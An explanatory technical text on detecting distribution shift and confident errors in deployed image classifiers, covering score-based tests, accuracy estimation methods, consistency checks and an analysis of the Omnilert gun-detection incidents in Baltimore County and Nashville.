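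When a test uses single scores, its detection rate cannot exceed its false-alarm rate by more than the total variation distance between the old and new scores. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to the same set of scores. For the new animals, it was between 0.09 and 0.19, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of familiar pictures could flag at most 24% of the new ones.

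A batch of scores carries more information than one score. KS(conf) compares a batch with the validation scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution:

1. Run the network on validation pictures, sort the confidence scores, and record the share of scores below each level.
2. For each output in a new batch of $m$ pictures, replace the confidence with the share of validation scores below it. If nothing has changed, these new values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
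3. Sort the values as $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and find the largest gap between them and an even spread:

$$\text{KS} = \max_{k} \max\left\{ z_k - \frac{k-1}{m},\; \frac{k}{m} - z_k \right\}$$

4. Raise an alarm if the gap is larger than a threshold $\theta$. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is approximately

$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

Suppose a batch of four pictures has the values 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. 75% of the values are at or below 0.35, compared with 35% if they were spread evenly, so the gap is 0.40. Four pictures are too few for this gap to mean much. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold for the gap is 0.163 for 100 pictures, 0.051 for 1,000 and 0.016 for 10,000, so larger batches make smaller changes detectable without raising the false-alarm rate.

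The test can also catch a camera that keeps sending the same frame. No single frame looks unusual, but every value in the batch is the same number $z$, so the gap is the larger of $z$ and $1 - z$, which is at least 0.5. About a dozen pictures are enough to trigger an alarm.

Overconfidence does not affect the test, because the test uses only the order of the scores. Sun and Lampert add that recalibrating the scores makes no difference, which is true if the recalibration keeps them in the same order. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order slightly, so an operator who adopts it should recompute the validation scores.

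Sun and Lampert report that the batch test reliably detected changed data where other tests failed. But an alarm shows only that the scores have changed, and a harmless change in the mix of animals can cause one. Bursts of similar frames can also cause false alarms, since the threshold assumes independent pictures. The test can also miss a small fault. A shortcut that affects 3% of pictures can move the gap by at most 0.03, which would usually go unnoticed in a batch of 1,000. Concept drift and a permuted class list don't move the gap, because they leave every score unchanged.

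### Estimating accuracy from mean confidence

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy on new images is its mean confidence on them. If the network is overconfident, this estimate is too high even without any distribution shift, by 5.7 points for Gogulapati's network.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using the change in mean confidence instead. If $a_v$ is the validation accuracy, and $\bar{p}_v$ and $\bar{p}_d$ are the mean confidences in validation and deployment, the difference of confidences gives the estimate

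$$\hat{a}_d = a_v - (\bar{p}_v - \bar{p}_d)$$

Gogulapati's network was right on 92.4% of held-out pictures. If its mean confidence fell from 0.981 to 0.941, the estimated accuracy would be 88.4%.

This version assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence, but accuracy usually falls by more. In the foggy camera example, mean confidence dropped by 7.6 points and accuracy by 17.2, so the method would estimate accuracy at 84.8% when it was actually 75.2%. Guillory and colleagues therefore also used artificially corrupted images with known labels to fit a line that converts a drop in confidence into a drop in accuracy. For the foggy camera, the line would have to convert each lost point of confidence into about 2.3 lost points of accuracy.

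The method was tested on a range of ImageNet networks. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, with the line fitted on other kinds of artificial damage.

| Estimate of accuracy | Natural shifts | Artificial damage | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in validation | 23 | 33 | 87 |
| Mean confidence | 9.2 | 7.6 | 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences, with fitted line | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.9 |

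Without the fitted line, the error on natural shifts was 7.2 points, still lower than the error from mean confidence. The method did worse than mean confidence on two of the eight kinds of artificial damage, both types of blur. It also failed on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong. Fitting the line on other natural shifts reduced the error there only to 29.3 points.

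Guillory and colleagues also tried measures of how far a network's internal features had moved. One of these, the Fréchet distance, matched the difference of confidences on artificially damaged images but did worse than mean confidence on natural shifts. Success on artificially damaged images is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on images from a real camera.

### Average thresholded confidence

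Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count outputs instead of averaging their scores. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has two steps:

1. On labelled validation pictures, find the threshold $t$ at which the share of outputs scoring below $t$ equals the model's error rate.
2. On new pictures, compute the share of outputs scoring below $t$. This is the estimated error rate.

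For a model with 90% validation accuracy, the threshold is the score that 10% of validation outputs fall below. If 25% of new outputs fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

The method treats every output above the threshold as right and every output below it as wrong. Both assumptions are false for some outputs, but on the validation pictures the mistakes cancel, because the choice of threshold makes them equal in number. For new pictures, the estimate is off by

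$$\text{true error rate} - \text{estimated error rate} = P(\text{wrong},\, \hat{p} \ge t) - P(\text{right},\, \hat{p} < t)$$

The next table shows what this means for batches of 1,000 pictures.

| | Below $t$: wrong | Below $t$: right | Above $t$: wrong | Above $t$: right | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 60 | 40 | 40 | 860 | 90% | 90% |
| New pictures, ordinary shift | 190 | 60 | 60 | 690 | 75% | 75% |
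| New pictures, with 100 extra confident errors | 190 | 60 | 160 | 590 | 75% | 65% |

In the last row, the classifier mislabels 100 pictures that it used to label correctly, with the same confidence as before. The estimate stays at 75% because ATC counts errors above the threshold as correct. An operator who monitored only this estimate would miss these new high-confidence errors.

On most of the shifts that Garg and colleagues tested, the mistakes still nearly cancelled. The table gives the average error of three estimates, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on validation data. The difference of confidences is computed without a fitted line. LIVING-17 has 17 broad classes of living things, and its "new varieties" are kinds missing from the training pictures.

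| Pictures | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, artificial damage | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial damage | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Satellite pictures | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| LIVING-17, familiar varieties | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| LIVING-17, new varieties | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three in every row, but its error on new varieties was more than three times its error on familiar ones. A white dog is a new variety to a network trained only on black dogs, so the row for new varieties comes closest to the errors that a gap in the training data causes. Using entropy instead of confidence reduced the error on new varieties to 11.4 points.

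These results come from a 121-layer DenseNet, an older design. Mean confidence would err in the opposite direction on the newer, underconfident networks that Hekler and colleagues tested. Underconfidence should affect ATC less, since ATC sets its threshold from the validation errors, but the gaps in the table may not be the same size on those networks.

Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC works for one simple model of a shortcut. Suppose an animal's shape contributes an amount $u$, spread evenly between 0 and 3, to the network's logit gap in favour of the right class. Coat colour adds 1 to the gap when it fits the class and subtracts 1 when it is misleading. The network then misclassifies the third of misleading pictures that have $u$ below 1 and gets all the others right.

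ATC sets its threshold at a gap of 0.5 in either direction, because a third of the misleading pictures (those with $u$ between 0.5 and 1.5) have smaller gaps. If misleading pictures go from 10% to 60% of the data, the error rate and the share below the threshold both rise from 3.3% to 20%, so ATC's estimate is exactly right.

This result depends on two conditions that a real shortcut may not meet. First, the shape evidence must keep the same spread. If all the new white dogs have $u$ below 1, the network misclassifies all of them, but only half score below the threshold. Second, the validation data must contain misleading pictures. The theorem's error bound grows as these pictures become rarer, and if the validation data has no white dogs, the operator has no errors from which to set the threshold.

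### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the accuracy

Improving these methods cannot remove the need for such conditions. Garg and colleagues prove that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new pictures unless the available information and the assumptions about the shift leave only one possibility for how those pictures should be labelled. This is true even with perfect knowledge of the labelled training distribution and the new pictures.

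One direction of the proof is simple. If only one labelling is possible, anyone who knows it can compute the accuracy of any classifier.

For the other direction, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two labellings $P$ and $P'$ that both fit everything known. Some pictures must then have a different chance of belonging to class 1 under each. Choose a classifier that outputs 0 for pictures where $P$ gives class 1 the higher chance, and 1 where $P'$ does. On all these pictures the classifier is wrong more often under $P$ than under $P'$, and its error rates differ by

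$$e - e' = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\bigl|P(Y = 1 \mid x) - P'(Y = 1 \mid x)\bigr| > 0$$

The pictures and confidence scores are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only this data must give the same accuracy estimate for both, and that estimate must be wrong in at least one. For example, the same 500 confident outputs for the reclassified feral dogs are right under the old rule and wrong under the new one, so accuracy on 10,000 pictures differs by 5 points even though the unlabelled data is identical.

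The theorem concerns arbitrary classifiers. For a particular classifier, two labellings may happen to give the same accuracy, so an estimate can be right by luck or because the shift is mild.

Some assumptions about the shift are enough to restore an answer. Under pure covariate shift, each picture keeps its old chance of each label. An operator who knows how much more or less common every picture has become can then reweight the validation errors:

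$$e_d = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_t}\left[\frac{P_d(x)}{P_t(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\right]$$

This works only if every kind of picture in deployment also occurred in the training distribution. If the training distribution had no white dogs, $P_t(x)$ is zero for a picture of one and the formula is undefined. The formula can't be used for pictures on which a gap in the training data causes confident errors.

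Under pure label shift, the weight is the change in how common each class is, $P_d(y)/P_t(y)$. The operator can estimate the new class frequencies from the outputs, provided that the classes look different enough. In the earlier example of the migrating herds, the model labelled 95% of zebras and 5% of wildebeest "zebra", and after the herds moved, 280 of 2,000 outputs were "zebra". If $q$ is the new share of zebras, then

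$$0.95\,q + 0.05\,(1 - q) = 0.14$$

which gives $q = 0.10$. The batch therefore contains 1,800 wildebeest, the model labels about 90 of them "zebra", and about 32% of the "zebra" outputs are wrong. The operator has found a concentrated group of confident errors without labelling any new pictures.

But the calculation is valid only if label shift is the true cause. If the operator assumes covariate shift, each output at 0.95 confidence keeps its old 5% chance of being wrong, and the 280 "zebra" outputs should contain 14 errors, not 90. Garg and colleagues give a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both assumptions. The operator has to choose between them using information other than the scores, such as knowing that herds migrate at this time of year.

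### Checking outputs for consistency

Knowledge of this kind can also expose individual errors. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes short programs, called model assertions, that check a model's outputs against facts about the world. A car cannot vanish from a video for one frame and reappear in the next, so if a detector's outputs imply that it did, at least one of them is probably wrong. Each assertion reads the model's inputs and outputs and returns a number for how serious the apparent error is.

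Kang and colleagues collected examples from people who work with these systems. Engineers at a company developing self-driving cars noticed that the camera model and the laser-scanner model sometimes gave different locations for objects. An assertion can count the objects that only one of them detects. For television news, an assertion can check that a presenter's identity and hair colour stay the same within a scene. For heart recordings, it can check that the diagnosis doesn't alternate within seconds, because medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses the rhythm disorder in question.

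Each assertion tested took at most 60 lines of code, and between 88% and 100% of the cases flagged were real errors. Some of these errors had confidence in the top tenth of the model's outputs, so a reviewer who looked only at low-confidence outputs would have missed them. The assertions can catch such errors because they don't use the confidence score.

A camera-trap operator could write an assertion that the predicted species must stay the same throughout an animal's visit. If the classifier labels seven of ten frames "cat" and three "dog", at least three outputs are wrong, whatever their confidence. If each visit involves only one animal, the sum of these minimums over all visits is a lower limit on the number of errors. Shankar and colleagues found that even good models often change their predictions briefly between nearly identical frames, so the operator should compare this sum with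 the same sum on validation data.

The figures of 88% to 100% cover only the flagged cases, so they do not measure how many errors the assertions missed. A white dog labelled "cat" in all ten frames passes the check, and a strong shortcut is likely to produce this kind of consistent error. An assertion can catch it only by using information that the shortcut does not affect, such as data from a second type of sensor.

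### Disagreement between models

Comparing two classifiers can also reveal errors on single pictures. An engineer trains a second network on the same data from a different random starting point and records how often the two networks disagree on new pictures. Whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. For example, if they disagree on 10% of pictures, their average error rate is at least 5%.

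Under a further assumption, the disagreement rate equals the error rate itself. Imagine a large number of such networks, and a group of pictures that a share $p$ of them label "zebra" and the rest "wildebeest". Suppose the networks are calibrated as a group, so that a share $p$ of these pictures do show zebras. A randomly chosen network is wrong if it outputs "zebra" for a wildebeest or "wildebeest" for a zebra, and two randomly chosen networks disagree if one outputs each label. Both chances are

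$$p(1 - p) + (1 - p)p = 2p(1 - p)$$

With $p = 0.9$, both equal 18%.

The assumption fails when the networks share a shortcut. If all of them learned from black dogs and light-coloured cats, they may all label a white dog "cat". Then $p = 1$ and the networks never disagree about white dogs, although every label is wrong.

In tests by Garg and colleagues, disagreement estimated accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with an average error of 6.6 points, better than mean confidence but worse than ATC. On new varieties in LIVING-17, its error was 23.5 points, barely better than mean confidence. For a classifier trained on MNIST and tested on other digit datasets, its error was 24.4 points, against 2.4 for ATC. Disagreement also failed in their simple model of a shortcut, which they attribute to poor calibration. In more concrete terms, two networks that give the misleading feature similar weight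 will make nearly the same errors, so they will rarely disagree when they are wrong.

A second network is more useful if it has different weaknesses. An operator could train it on pictures from another project, or on animals cut out from their backgrounds, so that it is less likely to learn the same shortcut. The disagreement rate would then no longer estimate the error rate, but the pictures on which the two networks disagree would be good ones to label.

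### Adding the distance from typical features

The layers before the final one also contain information that the confidence score discards. For example, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 computes 768 numbers, called features, for each picture just before the logits. Confidence is a single number, so two pictures with the same confidence can have very different features. If a picture's features are unusual for the predicted class, the prediction may be wrong.

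Shin and Kim built their error detector, CANARY, on this idea. It needs no further training of the network and no labels from deployment:

1. Take the features of correctly classified training pictures and find the 512 directions along which they vary most. Remove these directions, because they mainly separate the classes and confidence already reflects them.
2. For a new picture, measure the distance from its remaining features to those of the 100th-nearest training picture in the class that the network outputs.
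3. Convert the confidence and the distance to ranks between 0 and 1 among correct validation outputs, with higher ranks for higher confidence and for smaller distance.
4. Combine the two ranks, $s_m$ for confidence and $s_r$ for distance, into the score

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

Shin and Kim choose the weight $w$ that best separates correct from wrong outputs on ordinary validation images. It was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence ranks errors less well. Suppose an output has a confidence rank of 0.5, but its features are more unusual than those of 99% of correct outputs, so $s_r$ is 0.01. With a weight of 0.95, its combined score equals that of an output with middling features and a confidence rank of 0.41. With a weight of 0.70, that confidence rank falls to 0.09. Unusual features therefore lower the score much more in EfficientNet-B4, where they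 can outweigh high confidence.

Across five networks and 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, CANARY ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 cases by excess AURC, and in 379 by AUROC. The improvements were small: averaged over the shifts, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for ViT-B/16, from 0.853 to 0.858 for ConvNeXt-B and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4. The 385 cases are far from independent, since most involve the same kinds of damage at different strengths.

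Excess AURC fell by 11% for EfficientNet-B4 but by less than 1% for ViT-B/16. The gains were generally larger on natural shifts than on artificial damage. The largest gain was 0.019 in AUROC, for Swin-B on artistic renditions.

Gogulapati also combined confidence with a feature distance in *ShiftGuard*, but this made error detection worse. Adding distance to confidence and entropy reduced the AUROC on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 0.924 to 0.881. Among the 5,000 most trusted of 10,000 outputs, the number of errors rose from 8 to 34. The drop in AUROC was much larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test pictures, but it comes from a single trained network.

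The two methods differ in several ways:

| | CANARY | *ShiftGuard* |
|---|---|---|
| Features used | Those left after removing the main directions | All 512 |
| Distance measured to | The 100th-nearest training picture of the predicted class | The average of about 90 correct pictures of the predicted class |
| How the signals combine | Ranks, with one weight chosen for the best AUROC | Logistic regression, fitted to predict errors |
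| Test pictures | Shifted versions of ImageNet | Ordinary CIFAR-10 |
| Change in mean AUROC | +0.001 to +0.009 on three networks | −0.042 |

How the signals are combined probably explains much of the gap. Logistic regression adds up the signals after dividing each by its standard deviation, which was 0.074 for confidence. The difference between 0.9990 and 0.9999 is then only about 0.01 standard deviations, while distances can easily differ by a full standard deviation. Distance therefore largely decides the order of the most confident outputs, even though small differences in confidence were still useful there. Gogulapati suggests this explanation but did not test it. Ranks avoid the problem because they space the most confident outputs evenly.

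CANARY's results on CIFAR-100 also suggest that the type of network is not the main reason. Shin and Kim used an 18-layer network, similar to Gogulapati's, and found that the distance alone was barely better than guessing. The method gave confidence a weight of 0.90, and AUROC on damaged pictures rose by 0.004. Choosing the weight by its effect on the ranking limited the influence of a poor signal.

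Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error when the picture's features are typical of the wrong class. A strong shortcut could cause this. If a network has learned to recognise cats by their light coats, a white dog's features may be as close to those of the training cats as a real cat's would be, and CANARY would then miss the error, just as the confidence score does.

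## Inferring the cause from the pattern

An operator who finds more confident errors than the validation baseline predicts still has to work out what caused them. The following argument tries to infer the cause from the confidence scores:

1. Drift lowers a model's confidence along with its accuracy.
2. Errors due to drift therefore have mostly low confidence.
3. A systematic failure, in which errors share one cause and recur whenever a recognisable condition is present, leaves confidence high.
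4. An excess of confident errors is therefore evidence of a systematic failure.

Each premise is true for some shifts and some models, so the conclusion holds only as a matter of probability.

### When drift lowers confidence

Confidence usually falls when the appearance of the images changes. The best evidence comes from Garg and colleagues, who estimated error rates from the share of outputs below a fixed confidence threshold. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, on shifts that included artificially corrupted ImageNet images. Such estimates are accurate only when the share of low-confidence outputs rises by about as much as the error rate.

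Concept drift, by contrast, leaves every score unchanged, no matter how many outputs become wrong. Label shift, another kind of drift, can raise or lower mean confidence, depending on whether the animals that have become more common are easy or hard to classify.

A new class can also raise or lower confidence, as Ackerman and colleagues point out, although their drift detector relies on the scores changing. In one of their examples, a new class hardly affected the scores when it made up 4% of the pictures, and the detector detected it only once it reached 7%. A new species could therefore lower a classifier's accuracy by 4 points with almost no visible effect on confidence.

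### Lower confidence does not mean low-confidence errors

Errors can have high confidence even when mean confidence and accuracy fall together. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 pictures right with a confidence of 0.96 and the other 50 wrong with a confidence of 0.60. After the pictures change, it gets 800 right at 0.85 and 200 wrong at 0.95. Mean confidence has fallen from 0.94 to 0.87 and accuracy from 95% to 80%, but the wrong answers now have higher confidence than the right ones.

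The claim that drift errors have low confidence therefore needs separate evidence, which comes from studies of how well confidence ranks correct answers above errors. On average across the shifts Shin and Kim tested, at most about a third of errors could have had higher confidence than the median correct answer. The ranking was much worse on photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, and it stopped working in very thick fog.

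The premise is also about the share of errors that have high confidence, whereas an operator usually notices their number. In the foggy-camera example, the number tripled while the share hardly changed. A number well above baseline is good evidence that something has changed, but to judge what, the operator should also check how many of the new errors score as high as typical correct answers.

### Systematic failures at low confidence

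A shortcut produces confident errors only if the network relies on it heavily. The toy coat-colour network could range from nearly certain to undecided about a white dog, and three of the six chest X-ray models that apparently relied on drains mostly gave probabilities near 0.5.

Much of the research on confident errors cannot show how often systematic failures are confident. Lakkaraju and colleagues searched only among outputs above a confidence threshold, so they could not have found a systematic error below it. Kang and colleagues provide better evidence, because their consistency checks did not use confidence scores and still often found confident errors. However, they tested only four applications, one of which used heart recordings instead of images.

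If a model's scores are always close to 1, an operator can't use high confidence to identify its systematic errors, because all its other errors have high confidence too.

### When drift and systematic failure are the same event

The argument also treats drift and systematic failure as alternatives, but one event can be both, because drift is a change in the data and a systematic failure is a set of errors with a shared cause.

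Suppose that in January a farm with no white dogs starts using a network that learned from images of black dogs and light-coloured cats. In June a neighbour gets a white dog, and the network begins to label it "cat" with high confidence. This is drift, because the data have changed, but it is also a systematic failure, because the errors all come from the network's rule that light-coloured animals are cats.

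Both groups allow for this overlap. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that the mismatch behind such errors can come from biased collection of the training data or from differences in time, place or the definition of the task. Kang and colleagues list a change of domain among the causes of systematic errors. One of their examples is a detector trained on still photographs and run on video, where its detections of cars flicker on and off between frames.

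It is more useful to ask separately whether the data changed and whether one rule explains most of the errors:

| | One rule explains most errors | No single rule explains the errors |
|---|---|---|
| The data changed | A white dog arrives in June | Light fog makes most animals somewhat harder to recognise |
| The data did not change | A software update swaps two class names | The model makes the ordinary errors that the baseline predicts |

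The boundary between the columns is vague, because fog is also a recognisable condition and someone could call the errors it causes systematic. But light fog slightly raises the error rate for many kinds of animal, while the colour rule can make the network wrong about nearly every white dog.

An operator can often tell an old fault from a new one by asking what the system would have done with the same picture earlier. An unchanged network gives the same output for the same picture, so it would have labelled the white dog "cat" in January as well. In that case the fault existed before the dog appeared and revealed it. If a software update had swapped two class names, the old software would have given the right name. If the project had redefined a category, the same output would have been correct under the old definition.

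The cause affects both the repair and which old records need rechecking. The operator would add training pictures if the classifier is failing on white dogs, correct the list if names were swapped, and relabel the data if a category was redefined. If the white dog arrived in June, the operator doesn't need to recheck earlier outputs for this error, but if white dogs had been on the farm since January, every "cat" since then would be in doubt.

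### How much the pattern should change an operator's mind

An operator needs two mutually exclusive explanations to express the argument in probabilities. Let $D$ be ordinary drift, which makes many kinds of picture harder, with no single rule causing the errors. Let $F$ be a fixed fault, one rule in the model or its software that causes most of the extra errors. The case of the white dog that arrived in June counts as a fixed fault because the colour rule was already in the network.

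The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose ordinary drift is four times as likely as a fixed fault before anyone looks at the scores, so the fault has a probability of 20%. Let $E$ be the pattern of errors concentrated at high confidence, with a probability of 0.7 under a fixed fault and 0.2 under ordinary drift. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid D)} = \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.7}{0.2} = 0.875$$

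Odds of 0.875 to 1 correspond to a probability of 47%. The pattern more than doubles the probability of a fault, but drift is still slightly more likely.

Knowing more precisely how often fixed faults produce the pattern would not help much. Even if they always did, the odds of a fault would rise only to 1.25, or a probability of 56%, because drift produces the same pattern one time in five. If the pattern is absent, the probability of a fault falls to about 9%, so low-confidence errors do not rule one out.

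A second observation can help more. Suppose the operator finds that the errors share visible content, such as a light coat, and that such shared content is six times as likely under a fixed fault as under drift. If the two observations are independent given the cause, the odds of a fault become 0.875 × 6 = 5.25, which raises its probability to 84%.

The independence condition matters a good deal because drift that produces confident errors, such as thick fog, may also tend to produce errors of one type. Suppose shared content has a probability of 0.6 under a fixed fault and 0.1 under drift overall, but 0.4 under drift that produces confident errors. Once the operator has seen the confidence pattern, shared content is only 1.5 times as likely under a fault as under drift. It then raises the probability of a fault to 57%, rather than the 84% calculated by assuming independence.

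An operator with a log of past incidents could replace these invented numbers with actual counts, though most logs will be too short to give more than a rough estimate. The calculation also leaves out wrong reference labels, which can produce the same pattern but are neither drift nor a fault in the system.

### Matching the errors to a cause

Confidence is more informative when considered alongside what the errors are and when they began. The table gives the typical pattern for each cause, though every row has exceptions.

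| Cause | Confidence on errors | Content in common | When errors begin | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild blur or fog | Mostly below that of right outputs | Poor image quality, many animals | With the weather or as a camera ages | Compare error rates by camera and date |
| Thick fog | Can stay high | Often the same default output | With the weather | Ask whether a person can identify the animal |
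| Label shift | Same as before for each true class | Errors collect in one output class | When the mix of animals changes | Compare error rates for each true class |
| New class | Low to high | One kind of animal not on the list | When it first appears | Let reviewers answer "none of these" |
| Concept drift | As high as for right outputs | One redefined category | When the rule changes | Label the pictures under both rules |
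| Shortcut | Often high, but can be low | A feature that is rarer among right outputs | On the first day, or when the feature appears | Test new pictures with and without the feature |
| Wrong reference labels | Often high | One reviewer, or ambiguous pictures | When reviewers or instructions change | Relabel without showing the old label |
| Permuted class list | As high as for right outputs | One name consistently replaces another | At a software release | Run stored validation pictures |
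| Colour or pixel-value fault | Lower or higher, depending on the fault | All pictures, or only those in colour | At a software release | Run stored validation pictures |
| Backdoor | Usually high | A trigger and one output class | Whenever someone uses the trigger | Test whether the output survives blending or dropout |

The rows for a redefined category, a permuted class list and many wrong labels share the same confidence pattern, in which errors score as high as correct answers. Telling these causes apart requires the date and content of the errors.

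### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with checks that are cheap or that could invalidate the later ones.

1. **Reference labels.** Have someone relabel the apparent errors without seeing the old label or the model's output. Do the same for the validation errors, since the baseline contains wrong labels too. Kang and colleagues found that several groups wanted to use consistency checks on human labels as well as on model outputs. Labels for one animal's visit, for example, should all name the same species.
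2. **Software changes.** Run stored validation pictures through the deployed system and compare names and scores with the original results. The date of onset can also help. Ackerman and colleagues describe change-point tests, which estimate when a sequence of scores began to differ while keeping the false-alarm rate fixed. A date that matches a release is a strong clue. A permuted list doesn't move the scores, so the operator would have to date it from labelled errors.
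3. **Baseline.** Recalculate the ratio to the validation baseline with the corrected labels, and find out whether anyone has rescaled the scores. If no excess remains, there may be nothing further to explain.
4. **Shared content.** Compare the errors with right outputs from the same period, and test any common feature on new pictures. It is also worth asking what the training set lacked. Kang and colleagues give the example of a training set with no snow-covered cars.
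5. **New classes.** Ask reviewers whether any pictures show something outside the list, and look for an output class that has become more common. When Ackerman and colleagues raised the share of a new class to 15%, their network labelled more pictures "car".
6. **Signs of attack.** Look for small marks or objects that recur in the errors, and find out who could have altered the pictures or the training data. Ackerman and colleagues recall a well-known picture of a panda that a network recognised with about 60% confidence. After someone added noise, the network labelled it a gibbon with over 99%.

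An attack is the last cause to check for because it is unlikely in a closed camera network that uses its own training data, and because tests for attacks also flag clean images. An operator who accepts uploads from strangers, or who downloaded the model from an unknown source, should check for an attack much earlier. Where errors can cause serious harm, the operator should also stop accepting confident outputs automatically until the checks are complete.

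Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 confident outputs and find 60 errors, compared with 20 expected from the baseline. After they relabel the sample and the baseline data, 48 errors remain, compared with 16 expected. The stored validation pictures give the same results as before, which makes a software fault unlikely. Of the 48 errors, 30 are pictures of light-coated dogs, although only 38 of the 952 correct outputs show such dogs. The other 18 errors are close to the 16 expected for the whole sample. Reviewers find no new species, and the project collected all the training pictures itself. A shortcut based on coat colour is now the leading explanation, and the operator can test it on new pictures of light and dark dogs.

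### The gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student who was holding a bag of Doritos. The software, from Omnilert, searches security camera images for objects that look like firearms. It detects objects rather than classifying whole images, but the same questions apply to its scores.

*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that Omnilert's staff review alerts that reach a set threshold before forwarding them to a school. They forwarded this one at 7:04 p.m. Three officials reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. According to the students' November 2026 lawsuit, summarised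 in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, police with guns drawn handcuffed and searched four teenagers.

The school system's statement gives no confidence score. According to both Matthews and IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. No court has ruled on the allegations, and neither report gives scores for any other alerts.

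Even if the 90% figure is right, it is weak evidence of a fault. A calibrated detector would misidentify one in ten of the objects it scored at 90%. According to The Baltimore Banner, the school system's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. With that many alerts, a false one at 90% would be unsurprising even if the software had no fault.

The totals are also inconclusive. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the incident, found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the schools required anyone to notify the police. If both figures cover the same period, police notification was required for fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit count the other 99% of forwarded alerts as false positives, but Matthews points out that some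 involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

Suppose, to simplify, that 99 of every 100 forwarded alerts were false. If each had a score of 0.90, the expected number of false alerts would be 10, and the observed-to-expected ratio would be 9.9. If each had a score of 0.05, the expected number would be 95, and the ratio would be about 1. The published totals could therefore come from either a very overconfident detector or a well-calibrated one with a low threshold.

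A low threshold would fit Omnilert's account of its design. The company told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that it sends people anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. The students' lawyer told the station that the county has 12 false positives a day. The school system reports roughly 7,000 cameras, so that rate works out to about one false positive per camera every 19 months. Because guns in schools are so rare, nearly every alert can be false even if each camera seldom raises one.

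In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, an Omnilert spokesperson blames this alert on the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it. The inspector general's report instead emphasises the movement, position and angle of his hand. Either explanation could describe a shortcut, but one picture cannot establish that. Testing the hand's position, for example, would require comparing how often hands in that position appear in false alerts and in pictures the software did not flag, which neither account does.

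Omnilert's reviewers also passed the picture on, which suggests that people may have found it hard to classify too. If so, an odd rule in the software is a less likely explanation, although the alert may have primed the reviewers to see a gun. The student later saw the picture and told *The Baltimore Banner* that it looked like a bag of chips.

Drift could also explain the alert, which came on an October evening, when the light differs from that of a school day. An analyst would need false-alarm rates by hour to test this, and none of these accounts includes them.

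The inspector general found no bias in the system, reasoning that it detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. A network can still respond to a feature it wasn't meant to use, as the white-dog example shows, so investigators would need to compare false-alarm rates for different groups of students to rule out unequal errors.

Officials recognised the mistake within two minutes, so the cause of the score would not explain the armed response. The inspector general found that someone who enlarged the picture on a phone could miss the cancellation message. The principal said she noticed the message only after speaking to the police.

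### The missed gun in Nashville

Omnilert's system also failed to detect a gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. An injured student sued the company in May 2026, alleging that it had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility limit the system. No court has established these claims.

The detector's scores for the gun in each frame where a camera could see it would help identify the cause here. Scores just below the threshold would suggest that Omnilert had set the threshold too high. Scores near zero with the gun in plain view would point to a gap in the training data or another fault. If no camera had a clear view, a better model would not have helped. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* describes the gun as hidden, which favours the last explanation, but neither CBS News nor Matthews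 gives scores that could confirm it.
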